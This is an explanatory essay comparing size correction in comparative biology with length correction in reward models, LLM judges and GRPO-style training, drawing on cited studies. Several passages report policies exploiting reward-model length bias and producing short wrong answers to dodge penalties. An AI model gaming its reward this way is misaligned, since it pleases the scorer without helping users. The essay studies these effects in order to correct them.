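# Correcting for size in biology and for length in reward models: which statistical pitfalls carry over

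## Why do biologists correct for body size, and AI researchers for length?

Size correction is a family of statistical methods for comparing traits between organisms of different size. Metabolic rate, brain mass, lifespan and many other traits change with body mass, so a raw difference between two animals mixes the effect of size with the effect a biologist wants to study. Researchers who train and test language models have a similar problem with length, because the automatic scores they rely on have tended to rise with the length of an answer, whether or not the extra words help the reader. Their usual corrections have the same mathematical form as earlier ones from biology, which biologists have argued about since the 1890s. No publication appears to compare the two literatures as a whole, so most parallels between them are inferences from the shared mathematics rather than reported findings.

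A 320-gram rat uses more energy per hour than a 20-gram mouse because it has more tissue to keep alive, but it uses less energy per gram. A physiologist who wants to know whether rats and mice differ in anything besides size can't rely on either the totals or the per-gram figures, because both vary with body size.

Now suppose an automatic grader scores two answers to the same question, one of 150 tokens and one of 600, and gives the longer one the higher score. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit language models read and write.) The longer answer may contain an explanation that the shorter one lacks, or it may say the same thing four times. We can't tell which from the score alone.

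### Allometry and isometry

Allometry is the way a trait changes with body size. Biologists often write it as a power law:

trait = a × size^b

The coefficient a sets the overall level, and the exponent b sets how steeply the trait rises with size. On logarithmic scales the curve becomes a straight line with slope b, log(trait) = log(a) + b × log(size). The concept of allometry began with Julian Huxley's finding that pairs of body measurements often fall close to a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales (Klingenberg 2016, *Size, shape, and form*). When b equals 1, the trait is proportional to size, which biologists call isometry. The trait grows faster than the body as a whole when b is above 1 (positive allometry) and more slowly when b is below 1 (negative allometry).

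Metabolic rate rises more slowly than body mass. According to Glazier (2022), in *Complications with body-size correction in comparative biology*, traditional theory gives it an exponent of 2/3 or 3/4. The rat in the example is 16 times as heavy as the mouse. With an exponent of 3/4, it uses 16^(3/4) = 8 times as much energy in total but half as much per gram, so a per-gram comparison would show a twofold difference even if both species lay exactly on the same curve. The choice of exponent also matters. With 2/3, the expected factor is only about 6.3, and a rat that used eight times as much energy as the mouse would be 26 percent above expectation.

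### Reward models, judges and win rates

A reward model gives a response a numerical score meant to predict human preference. Its training data consist of prompts with two responses each and a label for the better one. The label may come from a person, from upvotes on a forum or from another model. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores R(A) and R(B):

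P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning, and a two-point lead to 88 percent. Developers then train a language model, the policy, to produce responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, so if long responses score well because they are long, the policy learns to write long responses.

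Researchers can also evaluate answers with an LLM judge, without training a separate scoring model. They show a language model a question and two answers and ask which answer is better. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers that model's answer to a fixed baseline model's answer.

In both settings, length bias is the part of a score's dependence on length that quality does not justify. Even Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), whose paper *A Long Way to Go* did much to draw attention to the problem, grant that length may be legitimate to reward, since a longer answer may be more informative.

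### Three corrections in two fields

The oldest correction is the ratio. The biologist divides the trait y by body size x, or by a power of it:

corrected value = y / x, or y / x^b

Animal scientists have long divided metabolic rate by mass to the power 3/4, which they call metabolic body size. In the mouse and rat example, this removes the whole difference because both animals lie on the 3/4 curve. Dividing by mass itself removes a size difference only when the trait is isometric, meaning proportional to mass. The equivalent of this plain ratio for language models is a score or log-probability per token. A language model computes the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-probability falls with nearly every token added. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average that does not fall just because the response is longer.

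A residual index replaces division with subtraction. The biologist fits a line to many animals or species, usually on logarithmic scales, and keeps each one's distance above or below it:

corrected value = y − (α + βx)

Here α and β are the intercept and slope of the fitted line. Using the index means treating these distances as if they were measurements of a size-free trait, which introduces errors of its own. Length penalties on rewards are a correction of the same kind. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe a widely adopted version that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character, and they set the amount at 0.001.

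At roughly four characters per token, the two answers above run to 600 and 2,400 characters, so with that penalty the short one loses 0.6 points and the long one 2.4. The long answer now needs a raw lead of more than 1.8 points to stay ahead. If the reward model had given it an 80 percent chance of being the better answer, a lead of about 1.4 points, the short answer would now be favored, with a 60 percent chance of being better.

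A penalty of this kind amounts to taking a residual with a hand-chosen slope. Huang and colleagues instead use the scores themselves to estimate how reward depends on length. They fit a smooth curve of reward against length to a large batch of scored responses, using LOWESS (many short regression lines, each giving most weight to nearby points). They then subtract the curve's height at each response's length from that response's reward. The procedure needs no new training or preference labels.

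The covariance model, or ANCOVA, does not produce a corrected value for each animal. It is one regression that estimates group differences and the effect of size together:

y = μ + g + βx + error

In this formula, μ is a common level, g is the effect of belonging to a group (such as a species or a diet) and β is the slope on size. Biologists are interested in g, the difference between groups at equal size. The counterpart for language models is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the AlpacaEval leaderboard. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as removing the length term from a regression of the judge's preferences. The result estimates how often a model would win if its answers and the baseline's were equally long.

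| Correction | Formula in biology | Counterpart on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | y / x, or y / x^b | Score or log-probability divided by the number of tokens |
| Residual index | y − (α + βx) | Reward minus a fixed amount per unit of length; reward minus a fitted curve of reward against length |
| Covariance model (ANCOVA) | y = μ + g + βx + error | Regression of a judge's preferences with a length term, which the analyst then sets to zero |

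The methods match most closely in the middle row, where both fields do the same subtraction. They match less closely for the covariance model, because a judge's verdict is a choice between two answers, not a measured quantity like oxygen consumption.

### The dispute in biology

Objections to ratios are older than the word allometry. Karl Pearson (1897) showed in *On a Form of Spurious Correlation* that two ratios with a common divisor can be correlated even when the underlying measurements are not. Tanner (1949) brought the problem to medicine in *Fallacy of per-weight and per-surface area standards*. In a companion paper that year, *The Construction of Normal Standards for Cardiac Output in Man*, he wrote that the prevailing standards for the heart's output had already led to wrong conclusions. Atchley, Gaskins and Anderson (1976) found through large simulations, reported in *Statistical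 properties of ratios. I. Empirical results*, that forming ratios systematically changes the structure and distribution of data. Packard and Boardman objected in 1988 and again in 1999 that dividing by size assumes isometry, which many traits lack. Kronmal (1993) observed in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited* that researchers had largely ignored earlier warnings.

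Soon after 2000 the argument turned to residuals, which many biologists had adopted as the better alternative. García-Berthou argued in 2001 against running significance tests on residuals as though they were raw data. Freckleton added in 2002 that regressing residuals on another variable gives biased estimates when that variable is correlated with size. In 2020 Rogell and colleagues showed by simulation that including size directly in a regression can reverse the sign of another effect. Glazier objected in 2022 that diet, temperature, habitat and other factors change the slope on size, so methods that assume a common slope do not fully separate size from those factors.

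Each of these criticisms may have a counterpart in work on language models. Whether that counterpart matters depends partly on how much length bias there is to remove.

### How large is length bias?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Singhal and colleagues trained policies from Llama-7B, a small open model, on three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers from technical forums, with upvotes in place of preferences, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-made preference labels. On all three, the reward model's score correlated with length within a batch of responses (0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack, 0.67 on RLCD). Training against the reward model also lengthened the answers, from an average of 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT.

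They then replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response reaches a target length L (156 tokens for WebGPT). Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared the resulting answers with those of the model before preference training. The length-only policy won 56 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for the policy trained with the learned reward model.

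The simulated annotators' preference for long answers cannot explain the whole gain. Singhal and colleagues tested this by drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the length-only policy, yet they won only 48 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented repetition and similar padding, and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. If so, preference training did improve the answers somewhat, but the learned reward model contributed little beyond what a target length did.

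Singhal and colleagues also sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and calculated how much of the rise in reward occurred within bins, where length hardly varies. The share was 53 percent on Stack, 27 percent on RLCD and 2 percent on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure needs some caution because answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length. A stronger penalty on drift kept the lengths closer together, and the share rose to 15 percent. They also balanced the WebGPT preference data so that longer answers won only as often as shorter ones. The correlation between score and length disappeared, and the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, hardly better than guessing, which suggests that most of its earlier advantage over guessing came from length.

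Those results are now three years old, but newer models still differ greatly in how much they write. Borisov and colleagues gave 76 of them 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, such as a request for a capital city or a single shell command, and counted the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. The median excess varied by an order of magnitude between models. Comparing models therefore still means comparing answers of unequal length, and any length bias in the judge will favour one model.

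Two studies from 2026 measured that bias in LLM judges, though not in trained reward models, and their results appear to conflict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs of answers in which one answer elaborated on the other without adding facts and was about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter answer slightly more often than the longer one.

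By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no link between answer length and verdict. It audited 21 judges from nine providers, including all five of Soumik's, on MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 ordinary answer pairs with expert human verdicts. The Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge.

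| Judge | Padded pairs: share preferring longer minus share preferring shorter (Soumik) | Ordinary pairs: correlation of length difference with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The numbers are in different units. A score of +0.40 means the judge chose the longer answer 20 more times than the shorter one across the 50 pairs. A correlation of 0.01 means differences in length account for one ten-thousandth of the variance in verdicts.

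The more important difference is in the answer pairs. Soumik changed length and tried to hold content fixed, so a consistent preference for the longer answer is length bias almost by construction. Norman and colleagues used existing answer pairs, in which the longer answer is sometimes better and sometimes only longer. The correlation combines the judge's response to both, so it measures total dependence on length, not bias alone. A preference for padding might not show up if the longer answers in the collection happened to be slightly worse. Ordinary pairs also probably differ in length by less than a factor of 2.8, so any length bias would have a smaller effect.

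Soumik also tested 25 other pairs in which the shorter answer was a full answer cut to about 40 percent of its length, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges chose the complete version in 88 to 100 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o thus favoured longer answers when the extra length added content but not when it was padding, while the Llama and Gemini judges tended to favour them in both cases.

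Both sets of figures are open to question. With 50 pairs, the −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 is a margin of six pairs, which chance could easily produce unless the judge called most pairs ties. All the padding also came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was one of the judges. The audit's correlations, by contrast, are oddly small. In a sample of 2,391 pairs, even a judge indifferent to length would typically show a chance correlation of between 0.01 and 0.02 in either direction, yet nearly all 21 values are smaller than that. The judges saw the same pairs, so their chance errors are not independent, but combining each pair in both orders of presentation may also have cancelled part of the effect. Norman and colleagues warn that the result does not prove the bias is gone, since they used only one set of instructions and one measure.

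A correction should remove the bias and leave the rest of the dependence on length alone, so the padded pairs are the better guide for choosing one. They also suggest that no single penalty will suit every judge. A length penalty that brought Llama 3.3 70B close to neutral would push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards short answers.

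## When does dividing by size remove its effect?

Division is the simplest of the three corrections, and a little algebra shows when it works. Suppose a trait Y rises with size X along a straight line, with an error e for each animal:

Y = b0 + b1·X + e

Dividing both sides by X gives:

Y/X = b1 + b0/X + e/X

On the line Y = b0 + b1X, the ratio Y/X equals b1 + b0/X, which depends on size unless the intercept b0 is zero. If the intercept is positive, small animals have higher ratios than large ones even when all of them lie exactly on the line. For example, if Y = 20 + 2X, an animal of size 10 has a ratio of 4 and an animal of size 40 has a ratio of 2.5. If the intercept is negative, small animals have lower ratios. Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995), in *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data*, showed that when X and Y are jointly normal, the ratio is uncorrelated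 with X if and only if the intercept is zero.

This is the isometry condition stated for straight lines. A power law with an exponent below 1, such as the one for metabolic rate, flattens as size increases, so a straight line fitted over a limited range of sizes has a positive intercept.

Tanner gave an equivalent test that needs only summary statistics. It uses the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A fitted line passes through the two means and has slope r·s_Y/s_X, where r is the correlation between X and Y and s is a standard deviation. Its intercept is therefore:

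b0 = mean(Y) × (1 − r·CV_Y/CV_X)

To a first approximation, dividing a trait Y by size X gives a ratio uncorrelated with size only when r = CV_X/CV_Y, where r is the correlation between Y and X and CV is the coefficient of variation. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, dividing by size doesn't remove the effect of size from any trait that varies proportionally less than size does.

Allison and colleagues built a data set of ten cases to show how badly a ratio can fail. X and Y are uncorrelated, so there is no effect of size to remove. For division to pass Tanner's test, their correlation would have to be about 0.82. The ratio Y/X is significantly correlated with X (r = −0.675, p = 0.032). The intercept, however, is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.061). A researcher who followed the rule of dividing unless the intercept is significant would have divided and created a size effect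 where none existed.

Much of the correlation comes from one case, which has the smallest X (1.03) and a ratio of 3.30. No other ratio is above 1.17, and the correlation among the other nine cases is about −0.45. Very small divisors are risky in any data, and sets of model responses usually include some only a few tokens long.

### Two ratios with the same divisor

Division can also distort the relation between two traits. Suppose a biologist measures two traits that are unrelated to each other and to body size, then divides both by size. Small animals tend to get two high ratios and large animals two low ones, so the ratios are positively correlated. Pearson calculated that this correlation is about 0.5 if the two traits and size all have the same coefficient of variation.

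The figure comes from an approximation that holds when V is small. The proportional deviation of a ratio is roughly that of its numerator minus that of its divisor, so each ratio has a variance of 2V². The two ratios share the divisor's V², which is half of each ratio's variance. If size varies twice as much as the traits, the same calculation gives 0.8.

Allison and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented figures on diet. People who eat more calories tend to eat more fat and more sugar, so the two intakes have a correlation of 0.15. Holding total calories constant in a regression reduces this correlation to zero. Dividing both intakes by total calories instead raises it above 0.7.

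According to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, most authors consider such a correlation at least problematic, but they disagree about what makes it "spurious". Allison and colleagues sensibly argue that the two percentages really are correlated, and that the mistake is to read this correlation as the relation between fat and sugar at equal total intake.

The argument applies directly to language models. An evaluator might count the factual claims and hedging phrases in each answer and divide both counts by the number of tokens. Answer lengths often vary several-fold, so the two rates could be strongly correlated even if the counts were unrelated.

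### The case for ratios

The remaining term in the formula, e/X, is the error around the line divided by size. If the errors have the same spread at every size, dividing by X leaves more scatter in the ratios of small animals than in those of large ones. A 20-gram mouse would have 16 times as much scatter in its ratio as a 320-gram rat. Standard significance tests assume equal scatter, so their p-values become unreliable.

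Errors often grow with size, however, and then division can even them out. Nevill and Holder (1995), in *Scaling, normalizing, and per ratio standards*, based their defence of ratios on this point. Critics of ratios had recommended straight-line regression, which assumes constant scatter and, for the usual tests, normally distributed errors. Nevill and Holder replied that maximum oxygen uptake and muscular power appear to meet neither assumption. They proposed a power law in which the error multiplies the trait:

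Y = a·X^b·ε

If Y = a·X^b·ε, dividing Y by X^b leaves a·ε, which doesn't depend on size and has the same proportional scatter at every size. Taking logs turns the error into an added term, log ε, so the analyst can use ordinary regression on the logs. Allison and colleagues accept that a ratio may be appropriate under this model.

Physiologists have obtained an exponent of 2/3 for maximum oxygen uptake this way, which gives a standard in millilitres per minute per kg^(2/3). The power ratio avoids the main objection to plain division if the exponent is right.

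Sometimes the plain ratio is the quantity of interest. Runners carry their whole body weight, so oxygen uptake per kilogram is a better guide to running ability than uptake per kg^(2/3), even though it still depends on body mass. Similarly, a company that pays for every token may want to know how many problems a model solves per million tokens, although this ratio does not remove the effect of length.

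### Rewards have no true zero

Both the plain ratio and the power ratio need a trait with a meaningful zero. Metabolic rate has one, because an animal with a rate of zero uses no energy, whatever the units. A reward model's score has no meaningful zero. Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states formally that a set of scores that reproduces the preferences is unique only up to an additive constant.

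Division makes that arbitrary constant matter. Take a 100-token answer with a score of 2 and a 200-token answer with a score of 3. The model gives the longer answer a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and it would do so in every row of this table:

| Constant added to both scores | Short answer, per token | Long answer, per token | Higher score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/100 = 0.020 | 3/200 = 0.015 | Short |
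| −1 | 1/100 = 0.010 | 2/200 = 0.010 | Tie |
| −4 | −2/100 = −0.020 | −1/200 = −0.005 | Long |

When rewards are divided by length, adding a large enough positive constant to every reward beforehand makes the shortest answer win regardless of quality, and adding a large enough negative one makes the longest answer win. The preference data don't determine which case a developer will get. Subtracting a length penalty avoids this problem because the constant cancels when two answers are compared.

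A developer also can't use Tanner's test to check whether division is safe, because the test relies on coefficients of variation. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis of Differences* explains that a coefficient of variation makes sense only on a scale with a clear zero, which rewards lack. Subtracting 4 from every reward changes the mean but not the standard deviation, so the test would give a different result for what is in effect the same reward model. Biostatisticians had already met this problem with psychological tests. Most of those scores have no fixed zero either, so Allison and colleagues strongly discouraged dividing them.

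Not everyone who works on reward models follows this advice. In the technical handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) lists dividing the reward by response length as the first of three remedies for length bias. Just before that, in the same section, Roitman warns that raw rewards can have an arbitrary scale and offset, and recommends subtracting their mean.

Following both pieces of advice would create an incentive to pad bad answers. Centring gives answers of below-average quality negative scores, and dividing a negative score by a greater length brings it closer to zero. Adding anything to a good answer, even useful explanation, would lower its score.

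As a possible repair, Allison and colleagues suggest subtracting the fitted intercept before dividing, which gives (Y − b0)/X. For rewards, this would remove the arbitrary constant, because adding 4 to every score also adds 4 to the intercept. But the constant can differ between prompts, so a developer would need several scored answers to each prompt to estimate it. The method also still divides each answer's distance from the fitted line by its length, so if two answers are equally far above the line and one is twice as long, the longer one gets only half as much credit for it.

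### Log-probabilities do have one

Dividing by length is better justified for the log-probability of a response. This log-probability is zero when the model is certain to produce the response, and adding a constant to it would change the probabilities. Since it falls with nearly every token, a line through zero is a reasonable first approximation of its relationship with length. The per-token average removes the effect of length if tokens are about equally predictable in short and long responses.

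Machine translation has used this correction for years. A translation system compares candidate sentences by their log-probabilities, and the raw sum favours translations that are too short. Developers therefore divide the sum by length to a power α:

score = log P(translation) / length^α

Setting α to 0 leaves the sum as it is, and setting it to 1 gives the average per token. Suppose one candidate has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −8, and another has 14 tokens and a log-probability of −10. The shorter one scores higher when α is below about 0.66, and the longer one scores higher when α is above that.

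The formula has the same form as dividing metabolic rate by mass to the power 3/4. But biologists estimate b from how the trait changes with size, while translation developers usually choose the α that gives the best translations on test sentences. Their α can therefore compensate for other faults in the system, and it needn't describe how log-probability changes with length.

SimPO, a 2024 method for training on preference pairs, also uses the average. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) describes SimPO's score for a response as its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a fixed factor. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's by at least a set margin. Because SimPO has no separate reward model, its scores contain no arbitrary constant.

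Direct preference optimization (DPO), the older method that SimPO modifies, is less straightforward. DPO scores a response by the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the original model. In the theory behind DPO, this score differs from the underlying reward by a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when training subtracts one response's score from another's, but not if the two scores have first been divided by different lengths. Zhao and colleagues tested this length-normalised version of DPO. It may well be useful, but its score isn't the original reward per token.

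They found that DPO with scores divided by length consistently produced shorter answers than ordinary DPO. In translation, the same division makes outputs longer, because the score is used differently. A translation system uses it to choose among finished sentences. Their log-probabilities are negative, so dividing by a larger length raises the score more. In preference training, the division affects how strongly each response changes the model. Zhao and colleagues point out that it scales down the contribution of long responses, which otherwise have more tokens with which to widen the gap between the two responses' scores.

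### Dividing the training loss by length

Since 2025, the main dispute about division has concerned reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original version of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer.

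Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that dividing the advantage by response length biases the policy. Short correct answers are reinforced more strongly per token, which favours brevity, while long wrong answers are penalised less per token, which favours rambling. Dividing centred rewards by length creates the same incentive, because an advantage is also centred on an average.

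An alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, and no longer divides by the standard deviation. DAPO, another method from 2025, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table compares the three rules for a group with one correct answer of 200 tokens and one wrong answer of 800 tokens. To isolate the effect of length, it uses advantages of +1 and −1 throughout.

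| Rule | Weight per token, correct answer | Weight per token, wrong answer | Share of total weight, correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: each answer's own length | +0.0025 | −0.000625 | 50% and 50% |
| DAPO: total tokens in the group | +0.001 | −0.001 | 20% and 80% |
| Dr. GRPO: a constant, here 1,000 | +0.0005 | −0.0005 | 20% and 80% |

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers grew longer while rewards rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the improvement slowed, and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially longer than under Dr. GRPO. The comparison can't show how much of this came from dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO removes a second division as well.

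*RL in Name Only?* (2025) separately supports this explanation. It compared two versions of a simpler training method that also spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. The version trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than the version trained only on correct answers, as expected if weak penalties on long wrong answers make outputs longer.

The bias may have started by accident. The published formula for PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

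Removing the division also causes problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, attributes rambling to the rule that gives every token equal weight, because long answers then dominate the update. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) criticizes both this rule and the one that gives every answer equal weight. If wrong answers are longer than correct ones, equal weight per token shifts the balance of training towards the wrong answers, as in the last column of the table. Equal weight per answer avoids that shift but ignores how many tokens each answer contains.

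Medical statisticians call this the difference between an average of ratios and a ratio of averages. GRPO averages within each answer and then across answers, while DAPO sums over all the answers and divides once. Allison and colleagues show that the two calculations can differ enough to matter. In a Dutch study of gallstones, one group of 806 men had average skinfolds of 14.7 mm below the shoulder blade and 9.8 mm on the upper arm, a ratio of 1.5. The average of the men's individual ratios was 1.6. The difference between men who later developed gallstones and those who did not was also 0.1. The two calculations always give the same result only when the intercept is zero.

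Another argument for division resembles Nevill and Holder's. An answer's contribution to training is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers contribute more noise. *VL Norm* (2025) measured the variance of this contribution and found that it grows roughly in proportion to length. The paper suggests that the designers of GRPO and DAPO divided by length to keep training stable.

If so, dividing by each answer's full length overcorrects. When variance is proportional to length L, the standard deviation is proportional to √L. Dividing by L makes it proportional to 1/√L, so short answers become the noisier ones. Dividing by √L would equalize the noise, but it would only weaken the bias between correct and wrong answers, not remove it. No exponent is certain to both equalize the noise and make training unbiased.

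The direction of the bias is clearer than its practical importance. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as minor in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance at each step, and more serious in GSPO, a related method. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, when trained with GRPO's averaging, produced wrong answers that were considerably longer than its correct ones. This fits Liu and colleagues' account, but it is weak evidence by itself because hard questions also tend to produce long, wrong answers.

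### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

A more recent method tries to keep the advantages of a ratio without dividing by length outright. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, call it group relative reward rescaling, or GR3. It multiplies each answer's reward R by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to its group:

adjusted reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

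For mathematics and code, Li and colleagues set α to 0.33. An answer of average length then keeps 75 percent of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60 percent. The formula would approach plain division by length if α were very large, and would become a mild discount if α were very small.

GR3 multiplies because a subtracted penalty lets the policy earn reward without solving anything, by writing very short wrong answers that avoid the penalty. Under GR3, a wrong answer has a reward of zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a subtracted penalty rapidly shortened answers and worsened task performance at every strength they tried. Earlier methods had solved the problem by applying the penalty only to correct answers, which is equivalent to GR3 when rewards are either 0 or 1. GR3 extends the idea to rewards that vary continuously.

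That extension needs a real zero. A mathematics problem supplies one, since an answer is either right or wrong. For chat, Li and colleagues begin with scores from a reward model, which have no zero, and convert them:

R = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − score of a reference answer))

Adding an arbitrary constant to all scores for a prompt does not affect GR3, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The result lies between 0 and 1 and, under the Bradley-Terry model, is the predicted chance that the answer beats the reference.

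However, the choice of reference answer now has a similar influence. Suppose α is 0.33 and the two answers are the same as before, with scores of 2 and 3 and lengths of 100 and 200 tokens. If the reference answer has a score of 2, the adjusted rewards are 0.41 for the short answer and 0.51 for the long one. If the reference has a score of 0, they are 0.72 and 0.66, so the short answer gets the higher reward. This is still an improvement on plain division, because a developer can read a reference answer and choose it deliberately.

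The chat experiments used a far smaller discount, with α = 0.00133. For the same two answers, the length factors would differ by less than 0.1 percent. With so small a difference, length determines which answer ranks higher only when the rewards are almost equal. This can happen when both answers are so much better than the reference that R is close to 1 for each.

Even so small a discount can noticeably affect training, because GRPO rescales the differences within each group. Li and colleagues show that if all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the longer-than-average ones get negative advantages, however small α is. The researchers remove groups in which every answer has the maximum reward. During chat training, answers first grew longer, then shorter once quality had levelled off, as one would expect if length mattered mainly among answers that were already good.

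The chat results cover two models on two benchmarks. In Arena-Hard-Auto, an LLM judge compares answers to difficult user requests, and the scores are not corrected for length. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
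| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B with GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B with GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With GR3, Qwen3-8B gained 15.6 points on Arena-Hard-Auto while its answers grew by only seven tokens on average. Ordinary GRPO doubled answer length and gained slightly less. A judge that favoured long answers would have helped GRPO, so length bias can't explain GR3's lead, but it may explain part of GRPO's own improvement. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO raised the uncorrected Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points, while the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate fell by 6 points.

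## What goes wrong when residuals are treated as the corrected score?

Subtracting a fitted line avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero but has other problems. Ecologists encountered them partly while debating how to tell whether an animal is well fed. Body mass alone isn't enough, since a heavy animal may just have a large skeleton. *Beyond the burrow*, a 2025 study of desert kangaroo rats, used a common solution. It fitted a straight line of body mass against foot length and took each animal's residual as its body condition, so a rat above the line counts as heavy for its skeleton.

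Problems start when researchers analyse such residuals further. García-Berthou's *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) reports that 8 percent of the 1999 papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* and 2 percent of those in *Ecology* used residuals to compare groups. García-Berthou advised never using this method in place of ANCOVA.

### Comparing groups by their residuals

García-Berthou gave four reasons not to treat residuals as the corrected score. The slope used to calculate the residuals differs from the slope that ANCOVA would estimate. The test also uses too many degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information), because it doesn't subtract the one used to estimate that slope. The method assumes that the trait rises equally steeply with size in every group, which ecologists should check separately. Finally, residuals violate the assumptions of the test even when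 the original measurements satisfy them. For example, residuals from one fitted line add up to zero, so they are not independent.

The most serious problem is a wrong slope. The residual index fits one line to all the animals, regardless of group. If one group is both larger and higher in the trait for some reason other than size, the line is too steep, and the residuals understate the group difference that the ecologist wants to measure.

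*A Comparison of Analysis of Covariate-Adjusted Residuals and Analysis of Covariance* (Ceyhan and Goad, 2009) simulates two groups that differ in size, with sizes spread evenly from 0 to 6 in one and from 4 to 10 in the other. The residuals keep a fraction of the true group difference equal to the variance of size within groups divided by its total variance. Here those variances are 3 and 7, so the residuals keep only 43 percent of the difference.

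If an ecologist tries to avoid this by using residuals from the within-group slope, the test becomes too lax and reports too many differences that don't exist, whereas residuals from the pooled slope make it too strict. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) quotes this result from Maxwell and colleagues (1985).

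The within-group slope doesn't absorb the group difference, but the test ignores the error in estimating that slope. In Ceyhan and Goad's example, the group means are 4 units of size apart, so an error in the slope produces an error four times as large in the estimated difference. A test at the 5 percent level should find a difference in 5 percent of data sets that contain none. In large samples, the rates in this example are about 20 percent with the within-group slope and 0.3 percent with the pooled slope.

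Ceyhan and Goad's simulations agree with the second figure. They generated 10,000 data sets with no true difference and found that tests on residuals from the pooled line became extremely conservative when the groups differed greatly in mean size. ANCOVA's false positive rate stayed close to 5 percent, and ANCOVA was much better at detecting real differences.

They also dispute García-Berthou's claim that residuals should never be used this way. They show that residuals are safe when the groups' lines are parallel and the groups have the same mean size, because the pooled line then runs parallel to the others. An experimenter who assigns animals to diets at random can expect roughly equal mean sizes, but a researcher comparing two language models by their residual rewards usually can't expect equal mean lengths.

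### Residuals and correlated predictors

In *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, Freckleton (2002) extended García-Berthou's criticism from groups to continuous predictors. Using residuals biases the estimates when a predictor is correlated with size, which Freckleton considers normal in ecological data. Multiple regression avoids this bias by estimating both effects together.

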